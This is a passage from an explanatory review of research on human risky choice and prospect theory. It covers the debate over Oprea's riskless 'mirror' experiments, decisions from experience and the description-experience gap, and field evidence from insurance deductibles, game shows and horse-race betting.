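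Noise also doesn't explain some of the classic results. Incekara-Hafalir and colleagues found that people particularly dislike options that might pay nothing, but the basic noise model doesn't treat zero as special. Birnbaum's students changed their preference when he listed the same prize on one line instead of two. The models described here mostly deal with gambles that have a single prize, so they would need further assumptions about how people read longer descriptions.

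People may therefore combine noisy estimates with separate shortcuts. Researchers could look for such a mixture in choices where the prize is very large compared with the sure amount. Someone whose only limitation is noise will take the gamble almost every time once the prize is large enough. But if they also take the sure amount one time in five without weighing the payoffs, they will gamble at most 80% of the time, however large the prize. A researcher who fitted a model that allows only for noise would attribute those refusals to very imprecise perception, and so would overestimate how much of the person's caution noise can explain.

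## Are the departures mistakes or preferences?

A person with the average prospect-theory parameters would pay $3.34 for insurance against a 10% chance of losing $25, although the expected loss is $2.50. The extra 84 cents may buy peace of mind, in which case a regulator who banned the policy as overpriced would make the person worse off. Or the person may have misjudged what the policy is worth and would have welcomed a warning. The purchase looks the same in both cases, so the regulator can't tell from it whether to respect the choice or correct it. Since 2024, much of the debate over how to distinguish the two has concerned one experiment, in which people valued gambles and also riskless copies of them.

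### Boxes and mirrors

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, asked people to value sets of 100 boxes, each under two payment rules. In one set, 90 boxes contained $25 and 10 were empty. Under the first rule, a computer opened one box at random and paid out its contents, so the set was a gamble with a 90% chance of $25. Under the second, it opened all 100 boxes and paid the average, which was always $22.50. Oprea calls the second version the gamble's "deterministic mirror". A mirror involves no risk, so feelings about risk give no reason to value it at anything but the amount it pays, and someone who accepts $19 in place of this one loses $3.50.

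Oprea measured the values with price lists. Each row offered a choice between the boxes and a guaranteed sum of money, which rose by $1 with each row. Someone who prefers the boxes up to the $19 row and the money from the $20 row onwards values the boxes at about $19.50. For a gamble, this figure is a certainty equivalent. A mirror's payoff is already certain, so Oprea calls its value a "simplicity equivalent", meaning the plainly stated sum that a person judges as good as the complicated one.

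Ten of the twelve sets offered a 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% chance of gaining or losing $25, and the other two mixed gains with losses. In the main experiment, 184 people on the recruitment site Prolific valued all twelve under both rules. Some did all the gambles first and others did all the mirrors first. Everyone earned $6, and one person in five also received the outcome of a randomly selected row.

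On average, participants' valuations showed the fourfold pattern for both gambles and mirrors. For instance, they overvalued the mirror of a 10% chance of $25, although it paid $2.50 for certain. Oprea calculated that the pattern was 97% as strong for mirrors as for gambles. In each of the twelve tasks, the median difference between a person's valuations of the gamble and its mirror was zero.

Loss aversion appeared in both versions too. In the mixed sets, half of the boxes contained a loss of $10 or $15 and the other half contained a gain that rose by $2 from row to row. On average, people wanted a gain of one and a half to two times the loss before they accepted the gamble. The effect was about 80% as strong for mirrors, even though a mirror always pays a profit when the gain exceeds the loss. For instance, if half the boxes contain −$10 and half contain $14, the mirror pays a certain $2,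 but someone who requires a gain of at least $16 turns it down.

These results show that people can produce the classic patterns by mistake. Oprea compared each participant's choices about mirrors and gambles to argue that people make the same mistakes with gambles. Those who showed the patterns strongly for mirrors also tended to show them strongly for gambles (correlation 0.62). If the patterns came purely from feelings about risk, everyone should show them for gambles but not for mirrors, yet only 14% of participants did. Three quarters said they had used the same or mostly similar strategies for both.

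Oprea concluded that much of the behaviour behind prospect theory is a response to complexity, by which he means the effort or difficulty of working out what something is worth. Arithmetic doesn't seem to be the main difficulty, since the results hardly changed when 90 other people valued sets of four boxes instead of sets of 100. Oprea suspects that people first decide whether to value the boxes carefully or settle for a rough impression. When another 100 people stated their values directly instead of working through a list, the values changed about four times as much as they did when the risk was removed. This is a problem for anyone who treats such values as a direct measure of people's tastes. In a version with 113 students and five times the stakes, the fourfold pattern was weaker under both rules. It was only 82% as strong for mirrors as for gambles, and loss aversion was only 54% as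 strong.

Oprea argues that because these patterns reveal little about what people want, governments should not build them into measures of welfare or the design of policy. On this view, the 84 cents in the insurance example is probably an error, and a regulator would be wrong to count it as a benefit to the buyer. Oprea does allow that a person might sensibly accept such errors to save effort.

### Did participants understand the task?

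Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu re-analysed Oprea's data in early 2025, and Simonsohn described the results on the research blog Data Colada. They focused on questions that participants had answered before valuing the boxes. Four questions were about a gamble in which half the boxes contained $16 and half were empty, and four were about its mirror, which always paid $8. Participants had to say, for example, how likely they were to receive $16, which is 50% for the gamble and 0% for the mirror. Each question had only three possible answers, yet 75% of participants got at least one wrong.

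The other 25% gave median values for mirrors that were at or very near expected value, while their median values for gambles followed prospect theory. If people value a gamble oddly but its mirror correctly, a general difficulty with valuing boxes of money can't easily explain the odd values.

The re-analysis also found many dominance violations. Overall, 21% of participants gave incoherent values, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments by other researchers. Among participants who had answered every question correctly, the figure was 12.4%, still higher than in any of the earlier experiments. Banki and his colleagues concluded that Oprea's procedure was unusually confusing, and that the errors people made in it are weak evidence about the errors in earlier research.

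### How a price list can imitate prospect theory

Confusion could produce Oprea's results in two ways. Some participants may have mistaken the mirrors for gambles and valued them accordingly. Others may have stopped paying attention and switched from the boxes to the money at an arbitrary row. On a list from $0 to $25, arbitrary switching points average about $12.50 whatever the odds, so they produce what looks like the fourfold pattern, as randomly named prices do.

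Carelessness can also produce the correlation between gambles and mirrors. A careless participant overvalues both a 10% chance of $25 and its mirror by about $10 on average. A careful participant with the usual prospect-theory parameters overvalues the gamble by $1.20 and values the mirror correctly. In a sample with both kinds of participants, those who deviate most on mirrors will also deviate most on gambles, even if the careful participants' values for gambles reflect only their tastes. Simonsohn points out that the median value of this gamble rose steeply with the number of comprehension errors, to as much as $11, far above the $3.70 that prospect theory implies.

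Simple choices don't have this problem, because random answers split evenly between the two options. Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 article relied on such choices, so carelessness can't have created the large majorities it reported. But the procedure behind their 1992 certainty equivalents resembled a price list, so carelessness could have exaggerated the fourfold pattern there.

George Wu therefore ran an experiment with simple choices. According to Data Colada, only about half the participants chose a 10% chance of a prize over its expected value, whereas prospect theory predicts that most would. They did gamble more on unlikely gains than on likely ones, but showed no such difference with mirrors. Ferdinand Vieider, however, had earlier reported that people choose between mirrors almost exactly as they choose between gambles. His participants rarely violated dominance, so general confusion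 is a less convincing explanation of his result. The two results may conflict because the experimenters explained the mirrors differently and made them harder to value in one study than in the other.

### Means, medians and effort

Oprea (2025) argued in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the main finding disappears only if one both discards three quarters of the participants and switches from means to medians. Among participants who answered every question correctly, mean valuations of mirrors still departed from expected value in the direction of prospect theory, with high statistical significance. Valuations of mirrors and gambles were also about as strongly correlated in this group as in the full sample.

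Oprea adds that about three quarters of the departures from expected value were in prospect theory's direction, for mirrors as well as gambles. This is weaker support than it seems, because people picking values at random between $0 and $25 would land on prospect theory's side 90% of the time for the 10% and 90% chances, and 75% of the time for the 25% and 75% chances. A careless minority also distorts the mean more than the median. The means show that some people made errors in this direction, but most people who passed the test did not, as the medians show.

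Oprea has a stronger argument about the test itself. The questions were meant to teach the payment rules, so participants could guess, see that they were wrong and try again. The share who made errors on the mirror questions fell by more than half between the first question and the last. Only 10% consistently answered as if the mirror were a gamble. People who made more errors also departed further from expected value when they valued gambles, which mistaking mirrors for gambles would not explain. Oprea therefore thinks the errors mostly measure how little effort a person made.

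The two sides are closer on this point than they first appear. Banki and his colleagues call careless answers measurement error. Oprea replies that careless answers are among the shortcuts that mirrors were meant to detect, and suspects that much of the disagreement is about words. Banki and his colleagues even proposed estimating each person's true attitude to risk by subtracting their errors on mirrors from their departures on gambles. Oprea observes that this leaves little of the average departure.

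Researchers still disagree about how far the result applies. Carelessness on a price list pulls values towards the middle of the list, but someone buying insurance or a lottery ticket usually sees one price and decides whether to pay it. Oprea's data give good reason to distrust average values from price lists, especially with online participants, but are much weaker evidence that carelessness explains why people buy insurance. A value picked at random contains no information about what the person wants, so it gives policymakers neither a preference to respect nor a bias to correct.

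### Can a preference be a mistake?

The decision theorist Peter Wakker accepts that riskless choices can show the same patterns as risky ones, but argues in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* (2025) that attitudes to risk are still attitudes to risk even if they share some properties with other attitudes. He compares them to humans, who share most of their genes with other apes but are still called human.

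Wakker traces the misunderstanding to the word "preference". Economists usually use it to mean whatever a person chooses, wisely or not. Oprea uses it to mean the ranking that ought to count in assessing the person's welfare, and says so in a footnote. The claim that probability weighting and loss aversion are not preferences would be false in the usual sense, because people's choices display both. Wakker thinks the claim is correct in Oprea's sense, but old. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1979 that departures of this kind must lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences". They also based the value function on general principles of perception, such as judging temperature or loudness by comparison with what one is used to, so they never expected it to apply only to risk.

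Oprea takes a similar position in *Reply to Data Colada*. He says that prospect theory describes what people do, and that researchers have long disagreed about whether it describes tastes or shortcuts. He doesn't deny that the patterns are real, but presents the mirrors as evidence that they come from shortcuts.

On policy, however, Oprea would keep prospect theory out of welfare calculations, whereas Wakker would use it to correct the choices that go into them. In 2001 Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto and Wakker showed how to use prospect theory to estimate and remove the distortions in people's choices, leaving an estimate of what people would choose without the bias.

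The result depends on which parts of the theory one regards as distortions. Take the person who would pay $3.34 to avoid a 10% chance of losing $25. If the weighting of probabilities is an error but the curved value function is a real taste, the corrected price is

25 × 0.10^(1/0.88) ≈ $1.83.

If the curvature is also an error, the policy is worth $2.50. At $2.40, it would be a bad purchase by the first calculation and a good one by the second. The researcher can't tell from choices alone which calculation is right, and so has to justify the correction in some other way.

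### Three tests for improvable choices

In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of providing that justification. They call a choice improvable if a planner with the same information and goals as the person, but a perfect ability to find the best option, would choose differently. An improvable choice need not be a mistake. One person may be right to take a shortcut rather than spend ten minutes calculating, even if the calculation is worthwhile for a planner who can do it once for a million people. Because a finding of improvability might lead a government to overrule people, Bernheim and colleagues worry more about wrongly calling a choice improvable than about missing one that is.

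Their experiments, which involved more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions, tested the common-ratio effect and people's reluctance to take small gambles, but not the fourfold pattern. People chose between a sure amount and a chance of $30. The sure amount was $1 above the gamble's expected value half the time and $1 below it the other half, so someone who maximised expected value would take it half the time. For an 80% chance of $30, for example, the sure amount was $23 or $25. In other questions, the researchers divided both chances by five, so people chose between a 20% chance of $23 or $25 and a 16% chance of $30.

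Participants chose between two bags of coloured tickets. Each question also had a riskless version, in which every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, sometimes written as a formula such as 0.80 × $30. The right answer in this version was the bag with the larger payment.

The main experiment had 999 participants, and each of the three tests gave a different verdict on their choices.

| Test | A choice or pattern is suspect if | Verdict on caution and the common-ratio effect |
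|---|---|---|
| Understanding | the person describes the options wrongly | not the result of errors |
| Confidence | the person reports low confidence in the choice | their absence is the error |
| Mirrors | the same pattern appears without risk | the result of errors |

For the first test, participants filled in a table with the chance and payment for each colour of ticket. They got 11% of the tables for gambles wrong. They took the sure amount 75% of the time when the table was right and 67% when it was wrong. The common-ratio effect was also larger when the table was right, so misreading the question doesn't explain either pattern. But the test doesn't catch every error. In the riskless version, where the researchers knew the right answers, about a quarter of the wrong choices came from people who had filled in the table correctly.

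For the second test, participants rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. When they rated it below 50, they took the sure amount 43% of the time, compared with 78% for other choices, and the common-ratio effect reversed. If low confidence is a sign of error, these results imply that people should be more cautious than they are.

The third test is Oprea's method. When people filled in the tables only after making all their choices, they chose the smaller payment in 24% of riskless questions, and these errors resembled their choices between gambles. They took the plainly stated amount 64% of the time instead of the correct 50%, and they showed a common-ratio effect of 14 percentage points, compared with 17 for gambles. By this test both patterns are errors, and a government would have grounds for correcting them.

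### What remains when people know there is no risk

Bernheim and colleagues then tried to prevent people from mistaking the riskless questions for gambles. In one version, participants filled in the table before each choice. In another, a red box reminded them that the question involved no risk. In a further experiment, closer to Oprea's format, participants saw the same picture for gambles and mirrors and were told only whether one ticket or all the tickets would count. Half also saw a reminder. The table below shows how often people took the sure or plainly stated amount, and the size of the common-ratio effect in percentage points.

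| Version | Sure amount, gambles | Same option, no risk | Common-ratio effect, gambles | Common-ratio effect, no risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables after all choices | 76% | 64% | 17 | 14 |
| Table before each choice | 74% | 55% | 15 | 6 |
| Reminder in red | 77% | 56% | 14 | 8 |
| Oprea's format | 78% | 60% | 14 | 4 |
| Oprea's format with reminder | 76% | 53% | 10 | 2 |

Choices between gambles barely changed, but answers to the riskless questions lost most of their resemblance to those choices. People still made many errors on the riskless questions, choosing the smaller payment 27% of the time in Oprea's format with a reminder, but these errors now showed little bias towards caution. Difficulty can therefore cause mistakes without causing the ones that look like attitudes to risk.

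The tables that participants filled in before choosing show that the rest of the parallel came from mistaking riskless options for risky ones. In 12% of riskless questions, participants described at least one option as risky. In those questions, they took the plainly stated amount 71% of the time and showed a common-ratio effect of 23 points. When they recognised that there was no risk, they took the plainly stated amount 53% of the time and the effect was 4 points.

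Errors on the comprehension questions also predicted which people would later describe riskless options as risky. This counts against Oprea's view that corrective feedback had removed the confusion, although the evidence comes from different questions and a different format. In the experiment that used Oprea's format, 75% of participants again made at least one comprehension error. Those who made none took the plainly stated amount in 49% of riskless questions, almost exactly as often as they should have. They took the sure amount over a gamble 81% of the time, compared with 75% for the rest.

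Bernheim and colleagues use that last comparison against the idea that inattentive people take the same shortcuts in both kinds of question. If inattention caused caution, they argue, attentive people should be less cautious. The comparison is imperfect because random answers in simple choices pull the share choosing the sure amount towards 50%, which makes inattentive people look less cautious than they are. But random answers can't explain why the attentive group took the sure amount 81% of the time.

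In the experiment with the red reminder, 82% of people said they had made calculations for the riskless questions, compared with 48% for the gambles. Only 57% of the second group's explanations mentioned an actual calculation. This fits the evidence from eye movements that people calculate when they see a use for the answer, but rarely for a single gamble.

A small part of the parallel may come from people's doubts about their own arithmetic. In another experiment, 375 people worked out the payments and then chose between two options. When the second option paid more, they chose it 93% of the time if only the first needed a calculation, but 84% of the time if only the second did. Someone who isn't sure that 0.80 × 30 is 24 faces a kind of risk even in a riskless question, and may reasonably prefer an amount that needs no calculation. An attitude to risk would then cause the error in the riskless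 question, which is the reverse of Oprea's explanation.

Bernheim and colleagues conclude that the mirror method does not reliably identify choices that could be improved. Their results remove one reason for correcting people's caution about small gambles, but don't show that the caution is wise. Their study also doesn't rule out Oprea's explanation of the fourfold pattern, because it used neither price lists nor possible losses. A regulator who wanted to overrule the buyer of the $3.34 policy would need evidence about insurance, such as proof that buyers misunderstand what it covers.

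### What people mean by low confidence

The confidence test fails for a different reason. Bernheim and colleagues asked 600 people to rate eight possible reasons for having been less than fully confident. Four implied that the choice might be improvable, such as having used an unreliable shortcut. The other four did not, such as finding the options almost equally good. One of the first four received the top rating in only 22% of cases for gambles, compared with 52% for riskless questions. The most common top-rated reason for gambles, in half of cases, was that the person could not know what the chosen option would pay. That would explain why people who took the sure amount felt more confident.

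Much of the evidence linking confidence to anomalies comes from Enke and Graeber's measure of cognitive uncertainty. In *A Note on “When Are Decisions Improvable?”*, their February 2026 response to a draft of that article, they deny having proposed the measure as a general detector of mistakes, though they admit that their earlier work was sometimes imprecise about this. They also object that the draft's list of reasons left out the most natural one, that people find it hard to work out which option they prefer.

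Their main objection concerns the reason people rated highest, "I can't know what I'll get." People who gave this reason might have misunderstood the question and reported doubt about the outcome, or they might have meant that the unknown outcome made it hard to decide. Enke and Graeber repeated the survey with 206 people and added a question that offered these two interpretations. When not knowing the payoff was the top reason, 74% chose the second interpretation. A separate data set also suggests that risk makes choosing harder. Across 948 choices between a sure amount and a gamble, people who faced the same choice several times contradicted themselves more often when the gamble's payoffs were more spread out.

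A follow-up question with two answers can't establish what people had in mind when they first rated their confidence, and people may have chosen one answer because it sounded more thoughtful. Even if Enke and Graeber are right about what people meant, they agree with Bernheim and colleagues that low confidence doesn't identify a mistake, since someone can find a decision hard and still make a good one.

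Enke and Graeber suggest that many anomalies may be reasonable responses to imperfect information about one's own preferences, rather than mistakes or unusual tastes. They illustrate this with two people who are unsure about a gamble. The first knows exactly how much risk bothers them but can't work out which option suits them best. The second could do the calculation but has only a rough idea of how much risk bothers them, and makes the best use of that idea. An adviser who can calculate could improve the first person's choice, but could improve the second's only by learning something about that person's tastes that the person doesn't know.

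## Do the biases persist with experience and with high stakes?

Departures from expected value might disappear with practice and large stakes if they are mistakes, but should persist if they reflect people's preferences. One-off choices between written gambles with small prizes can't test this. Someone deciding whether to back up a computer or start a business isn't told the probabilities, so they have to rely on what they have seen happen, and they may have far more to lose.

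### Learning the odds by sampling

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students at the Technion in Israel choices between gambles that paid 2 cents a point. Half the students read the payoffs and probabilities. The other half saw two buttons, and each press drew a random outcome from that button's gamble. They could press as often as they liked for free, and then chose one gamble to play for real. Each student faced three of the six problems below. The last two columns give the share who chose the option with the higher expected value.

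| Higher expected value | Lower expected value | Students who read the odds | Students who sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 | 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of 4 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 44% |
| lose 3 for sure | 10% chance to lose 32 | 64% | 28% |
| lose 3 for sure | 80% chance to lose 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of 32 | 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of 32 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 12% |

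The first two rows are the common-ratio problem with smaller prizes. When both chances shrank, the gamble on 4 became more popular among students who read the odds, as usual, but less popular among those who sampled. In every row, the students who sampled chose as if the rare outcome (in the first row, the 20% chance of nothing) mattered less than it did to those who read about it. This difference, called the description-experience gap, averaged 36 percentage points here and was statistically significant in every row except the second.

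Students who sampled chose the option with the higher expected value less often than those who read the odds (41% compared with 51%, averaged over the six problems).

### How often a small sample misses a rare event

The median student pressed the buttons 15 times in total, or about seven times per button. If an outcome has probability p, the chance of never seeing it in n presses is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Probability of the outcome | Missed in 7 presses | Missed in 20 presses | Missed in 100 presses |
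|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 1% | almost never |
| 10% | 48% | 12% | almost never |
| 2.5% | 84% | 60% | 8% |

In the fifth problem, 18 of 25 students never saw the 32-point payoff. As far as they knew, they were choosing between 3 points and nothing. Someone who trusted the sample and maximised expected value would also have turned the gamble down.

Small samples also tend to underrepresent a rare outcome even when they include it. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a prize, they will see about two prizes each on average, but about 392 will see fewer than two, 285 exactly two and 323 more than two. In the experiment, 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. When a gamble's rare outcome was attractive, these students chose that gamble 23% of the time, compared with 58% for students who had seen the outcome at least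 as often as expected.

### What remains when the sample is accurate

Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that this sampling error accounts for the gap, so we need not suppose that people weight probabilities differently when they learn from experience. In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (2013), Barron and Ursino argue that sampling error alone does not explain why people underweight rare events.

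One way to settle this is to give a second person a written description of the first person's sample, so that both have the same information. Two studies that did this still found gaps of about 5 and 10 percentage points. However, the method is flawed because if the first person never saw the prize, the second has to choose between 3 for sure and 0 for sure, and both will obviously choose the 3. Other researchers made everyone draw a large sample, such as 100 outcomes.

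In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The overall gap was 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the measure. It was about 20 points when one option was a sure amount and 7.5 when both were risky, so the 36-point gap reported in 2004 is unusually large. People who chose when to stop sampling drew a median of 20 outcomes in total and missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of cases.

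Wulff and his colleagues also looked at cases where the frequency a person had seen was within a tenth of the true probability. Six problems had enough such cases to analyse, and in five of them people who had sampled still gave the rare outcome less weight than people who had read about it. Sampling error therefore explains much of the difference, but not all of it.

Researchers disagree about what explains the rest. In the 2004 experiment, the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of choices and the first half only 59%. This suggests that people gave more weight to recent outcomes, which are less likely to include a rare one. But Wulff and colleagues found this pattern only when people could stop sampling whenever they liked. Someone who stops as soon as a draw makes one option look good will end on draws that agree with their choice, even if they remember the earlier ones.

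Attempts to measure how people weight the frequencies they have seen are even less conclusive. Of 32 analyses, 12 found that people underweighted rare outcomes and 14 found that people overweighted them.

Klingebiel and Zhu point out that the two groups differ in what they know as well as in how they learn it. Someone who reads that the chance is 10% knows which option is better on average, but someone who has seen one prize in ten draws can't be sure. In two laboratory studies, people who chose from samples responded more strongly to how confident the sample allowed them to be than people who knew the true probabilities did. Some of the gap may therefore be a reasonable response to weaker evidence.

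Sampling seems to make people better at following the averages they observe. In the meta-analysis, a median of 55% of choices between written gambles agreed with expected value. People who had sampled every possible outcome chose the option with the higher average in their sample 66% of the time, and those who had missed an outcome did so 89% of the time. Much of this improvement occurs because small samples exaggerate the difference between options, which makes the choice easier. Where the sample matched the stated probabilities, the advantage shrank to 69% for sampling against 63% for written gambles.

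### How a search strategy can look like risk aversion

Even people who see accurate samples may neglect rare outcomes because of how they process them. Hof, Zilker and Pachur (2025), in *How sampling strategies shape experience-based risky choice*, simulated 24 strategies for sampling from two options, none of which distorts payoffs or probabilities. The strategies differ in how often the person switches between options, how much evidence they need before they stop, and how they compare what they have drawn. Under a summary rule, the person adds up the payoffs from each option and stops when one total is far enough ahead. Under a roundwise rule, the person draws from both options in each round, counts a win for the one with the higher average payoff in that round, and stops when one option leads by a set number of wins.

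Consider a choice between 3 for sure and a 10% chance of 32, with one draw from each option per round. The gamble wins a round only when the 32 comes up. If p is its chance of winning a round, the chance that it gets k wins ahead before the sure amount does is

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

A person who stops after a single win takes the gamble 10% of the time. Someone who waits for a lead of two wins takes it 1.2% of the time, and someone who waits for a lead of three takes it 0.14% of the time. Gathering more evidence makes the choice worse because the person records which option won each round but not by how much. When the gamble is an 80% chance of 4, the person who waits for a lead of two takes it 94% of the time. The same strategy therefore looks very risk averse in one problem and very risk seeking in the other. The Technion students also took the first gamble less often than the second,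 20% of the time compared with 88%.

In the full simulation of 60 choices between a sure amount and a gamble, every strategy was risk-neutral overall. The roundwise strategies produced risk aversion when the gamble had a rare good outcome and risk seeking when it had a rare bad one, and both tendencies were stronger with frequent switching. When Hof and his colleagues fitted prospect theory to these choices, the roundwise strategies appeared to underweight rare outcomes. Summary strategies with little switching appeared to overweight them, although their main error was tending to choose whichever option was sampled first.

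It is less clear that people search in the way that produces the bias. Hof and colleagues applied the two rules to 5,627 real choices from the meta-analysis. The summary rule agreed with 72% of the choices and the roundwise rule with 68%, but the rules made different predictions for only 18% of them. In those cases, people who switched often were less likely to choose as the roundwise rule predicts, so the combination that most favours the bias, frequent switching with the roundwise rule, was relatively uncommon. An earlier analysis by Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig found the opposite, using less data and a summary rule that averaged payoffs instead of adding them.

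### Does feedback improve choices between written gambles?

People who read the odds and then see the results of their choices might use those results to correct their mistakes. In six online experiments with about 100 participants each, people made the same choice between a gamble described in writing and a safer option ten times in a row. They saw the results in some blocks of ten and not in others. Feedback made them gamble more, whether the gamble had the higher or lower expected value. It did not increase the share of choices that agreed with expected value.

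Learning doesn't seem to explain the extra gambling. When people knew in advance that a block would include feedback, they gambled more from the first choice, before they had seen any results. They were also less likely to repeat a gamble after it had paid off (62%) than after it had paid nothing (69%), as if they thought a second win less likely. Curiosity may explain part of the effect, because in some experiments people had to take the gamble to see its result. But people also gambled more when they saw the results of both options, especially if the prize was likely. Someone who turns down a 90% chance of a prize will usually find out that it would have paid, so people may gamble to avoid regretting that choice.

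Feedback has a clearer effect on choices about unlikely losses. When people choose repeatedly between losing 1 for sure and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, they tend to choose the sure loss at first, as prospect theory predicts, but come to favour the gamble after fewer than five choices with feedback. Both options have the same expected value, so the switch isn't an improvement, but the gamble gives the better result 19 times in 20. People seem to move towards the option that usually does better, which brings them closer to maximising expected value only if that option also has the higher average.

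### When large prizes have low odds

Experimenters can pair any prize with any probability, but in most real gambles large prizes are unlikely. A casino that charges $2 for a gamble would break even on average by offering a 40% chance of $5, a 20% chance of $10 or a 10% chance of $20, so it offers slightly worse odds to make a profit. It would lose money selling a 40% chance of $20 at that price. Timothy Pleskac and Ralph Hertwig showed in 2014 that when people don't know the odds, they estimate them from the size of the prize, assuming that larger prizes are less likely.

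The regularity could also save people effort when they do know the odds. All three casino gambles are worth about $2, so someone who compares them carefully gains almost nothing. An eye-tracking experiment with 92 people tested whether experience with the regularity makes people think less. Participants first put prices on 100 gambles. Large prizes had low odds for some participants and high odds for others, and for the rest the size of the prize was unrelated to the odds. Everyone then chose between pairs of gambles, most of which were the same for all participants.

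With no time limit, people who had learned that large prizes have low odds decided about 1.1 seconds faster than people who had seen no pattern, and chose the option with the higher expected value less often. However, they didn't look at reliably fewer payoffs and probabilities, so they were not simply guessing one from the other. A model of their choices and response times suggested that they decided on weaker evidence. With a limit of 1.5 seconds, when a shortcut should have been most useful, learning the pattern did not make people search less.

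These results support a modest form of effort saving. They also suggest that experiments may exaggerate how much people lose by it, because a habit that costs people little money in a casino costs them more when the experimenter pairs prizes and odds at random.

### Insurance deductibles

A deductible is the part of a loss that the customer pays before the insurer pays anything. Choosing one is a gamble with real money and much larger stakes than in most experiments. Sydnor (2010), in *(Over)insuring Modest Risks*, found that most buyers of home insurance chose low deductibles, even though the extra premium was significantly higher than the expected value of the extra coverage.

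Suppose lowering a deductible from $1,000 to $500 adds $100 to the yearly premium, and the household has a 4% chance of making a claim. The expected saving is 0.04 × $500 = $20. A household with logarithmic utility and $100,000 of wealth should pay at most about $20.15. Prospect theory's 1992 parameters give a 4% chance of a loss a weight of 0.097, which raises the value of the lower deductible to about $48 if the value function is a straight line. Probability weighting of this strength therefore explains less than half of the $100. If the household also weights the damage 2.25 times as heavily as the premium, perhaps because it treats premiums as an ordinary expense, the value rises to $109, which is more than the added premium.

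Barseghyan, Molinari and O'Donoghue (2013), in *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, used insurance deductible choices to estimate how much of people's caution comes from the curvature of utility and how much from distorted probabilities. They found that people substantially overweight small probabilities and that loss aversion alone could not explain the results.

The biases also appear when larger sums are at stake. Collier, Schwartz and colleagues studied the flood insurance choices of more than 100,000 households. Each household had to choose a deductible and a limit on the total payout. Over 94% took one of the two lowest of six deductibles, and 77% insured their home for at least its full replacement cost. If the curvature of the utility function alone explained the median household's deductible, the household's relative risk aversion would have to be 108, compared with 1 for logarithmic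 utility. The choice of payout limit would require at least 112. A person with a value of 108 and $100,000 of wealth would refuse a 50-50 bet between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum, however large. Distorted probabilities could explain both choices for most households.

"Distorted" could mean several things that insurance records can't distinguish. A household might buy the same policy because it overestimates its risk of flooding, because it knows the risk but gives it too much weight, because it follows the minimax rule of avoiding the worst outcome, or because it accepts whatever an insurance agent suggests. The records are evidence against the idea that people judge such risks mainly from their own past. With a 4% yearly chance of a claim, about two thirds of households would go ten years without one, and we would expect people who learned from that experience to buy too little insurance.

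### A television game show

The game show *Deal or No Deal* offers much larger prizes and gives contestants almost exact odds. In the Dutch version, a contestant owns one of 26 closed briefcases, which contain known sums from one cent to €5 million. Each round, the contestant opens some of the others, eliminating the sums inside, and a "banker" offers a sure amount to stop.

Post, van den Assem and colleagues (2008) found in *Deal or No Deal?* that contestants' choices depended heavily on earlier events in the game. Contestants became less risk averse after opening briefcases that dashed their expectations, and also after unusually good luck. Under expected utility, two contestants with the same wealth, utility function, remaining prizes and offer should make the same decision, whatever happened before.

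One Dutch contestant, Frank, saw the average of his remaining prizes fall from about €102,000 to €2,500 in a single round. Later, only the €10 and €10,000 prizes were left, and the banker offered him €6,000. He refused, although the offer was about €1,000 more than the expected value, and won €10.

Prospect theory explains such choices by supposing that the contestant's reference point has not fully adjusted to the bad news. If the reference point is zero, the offer is a gain, and under the 1992 parameters the gamble is worth only about two thirds of the offer. If Frank instead felt that he ought to win at least €10,000, the offer was a loss of €4,000 and the gamble was an even chance of losing €9,990 or losing nothing. Under the same parameters, the two options are then almost equally bad. The theory therefore correctly predicts a shift towards gambling, but it needs somewhat stronger curvature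 or weighting to predict that he refuses the offer.

However, researchers can't observe a contestant's reference point, so they have to infer it from the choices they want to explain. Contestants who have just seen six-figure sums may also find €6,000 small by comparison, as decision by sampling predicts, without feeling that they have lost anything. Contestants also chose to play a game of chance in front of an audience, so they may not be typical of people in general. Post and colleagues ran classroom versions with much smaller prizes and found similar effects of earlier luck, which suggests that neither the cameras nor the size of the prizes causes these effects.

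### The racetrack

Regular bettors have money at stake, see the odds before each race and learn the result within minutes. Yet they bet more on horses with little chance of winning than those chances justify, a pattern economists call the favourite-longshot bias. If experience made people neglect rare events, bettors would avoid these horses. In a 2010 article, Erik Snowberg and Justin Wolfers studied 6.4 million starts in American horse races between 1992 and 2001. Bets on horses at odds of 100 to 1 or longer lost about 61% of the money staked, while always backing the favourite lost about 5.5%.

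Bettors would accept worse average returns on long shots if they were risk-seeking or if they treated small chances as larger than they are. Snowberg and Wolfers separated the two explanations by looking at exactas, which are bets on which horses will finish first and second, in order.

Suppose that, leaving out the track's share of the money, $1 on a horse with a 10% chance pays $8 and $1 on a horse with a 1% chance pays $50. An exacta that depends on two successive 10% chances also wins 1% of the time. If bettors simply enjoy risk, they care only about the overall chance and the payout, so the exacta should also pay about $50. If they misjudge each 10% chance as 12.5%, they will treat the exacta as a 1.6% chance, and it should pay 8 × 8 = $64. Both explanations fit the bets on single winners equally well, but the actual exacta payouts were closer to what the misjudgement explanation predicts.

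This test works only if bettors distort each stage separately. If they worked out the overall 1% chance first and then overweighted it, the exacta would pay $50 under both explanations. The result therefore resembles Kahneman and Tversky's two-stage game, in which people also failed to combine the stages. It doesn't show whether bettors hold mistaken beliefs about long shots or weight correct beliefs unevenly. Utility-weighted sampling could also explain why bettors favour long shots, since a large payout comes to mind more easily than its probability warrants.

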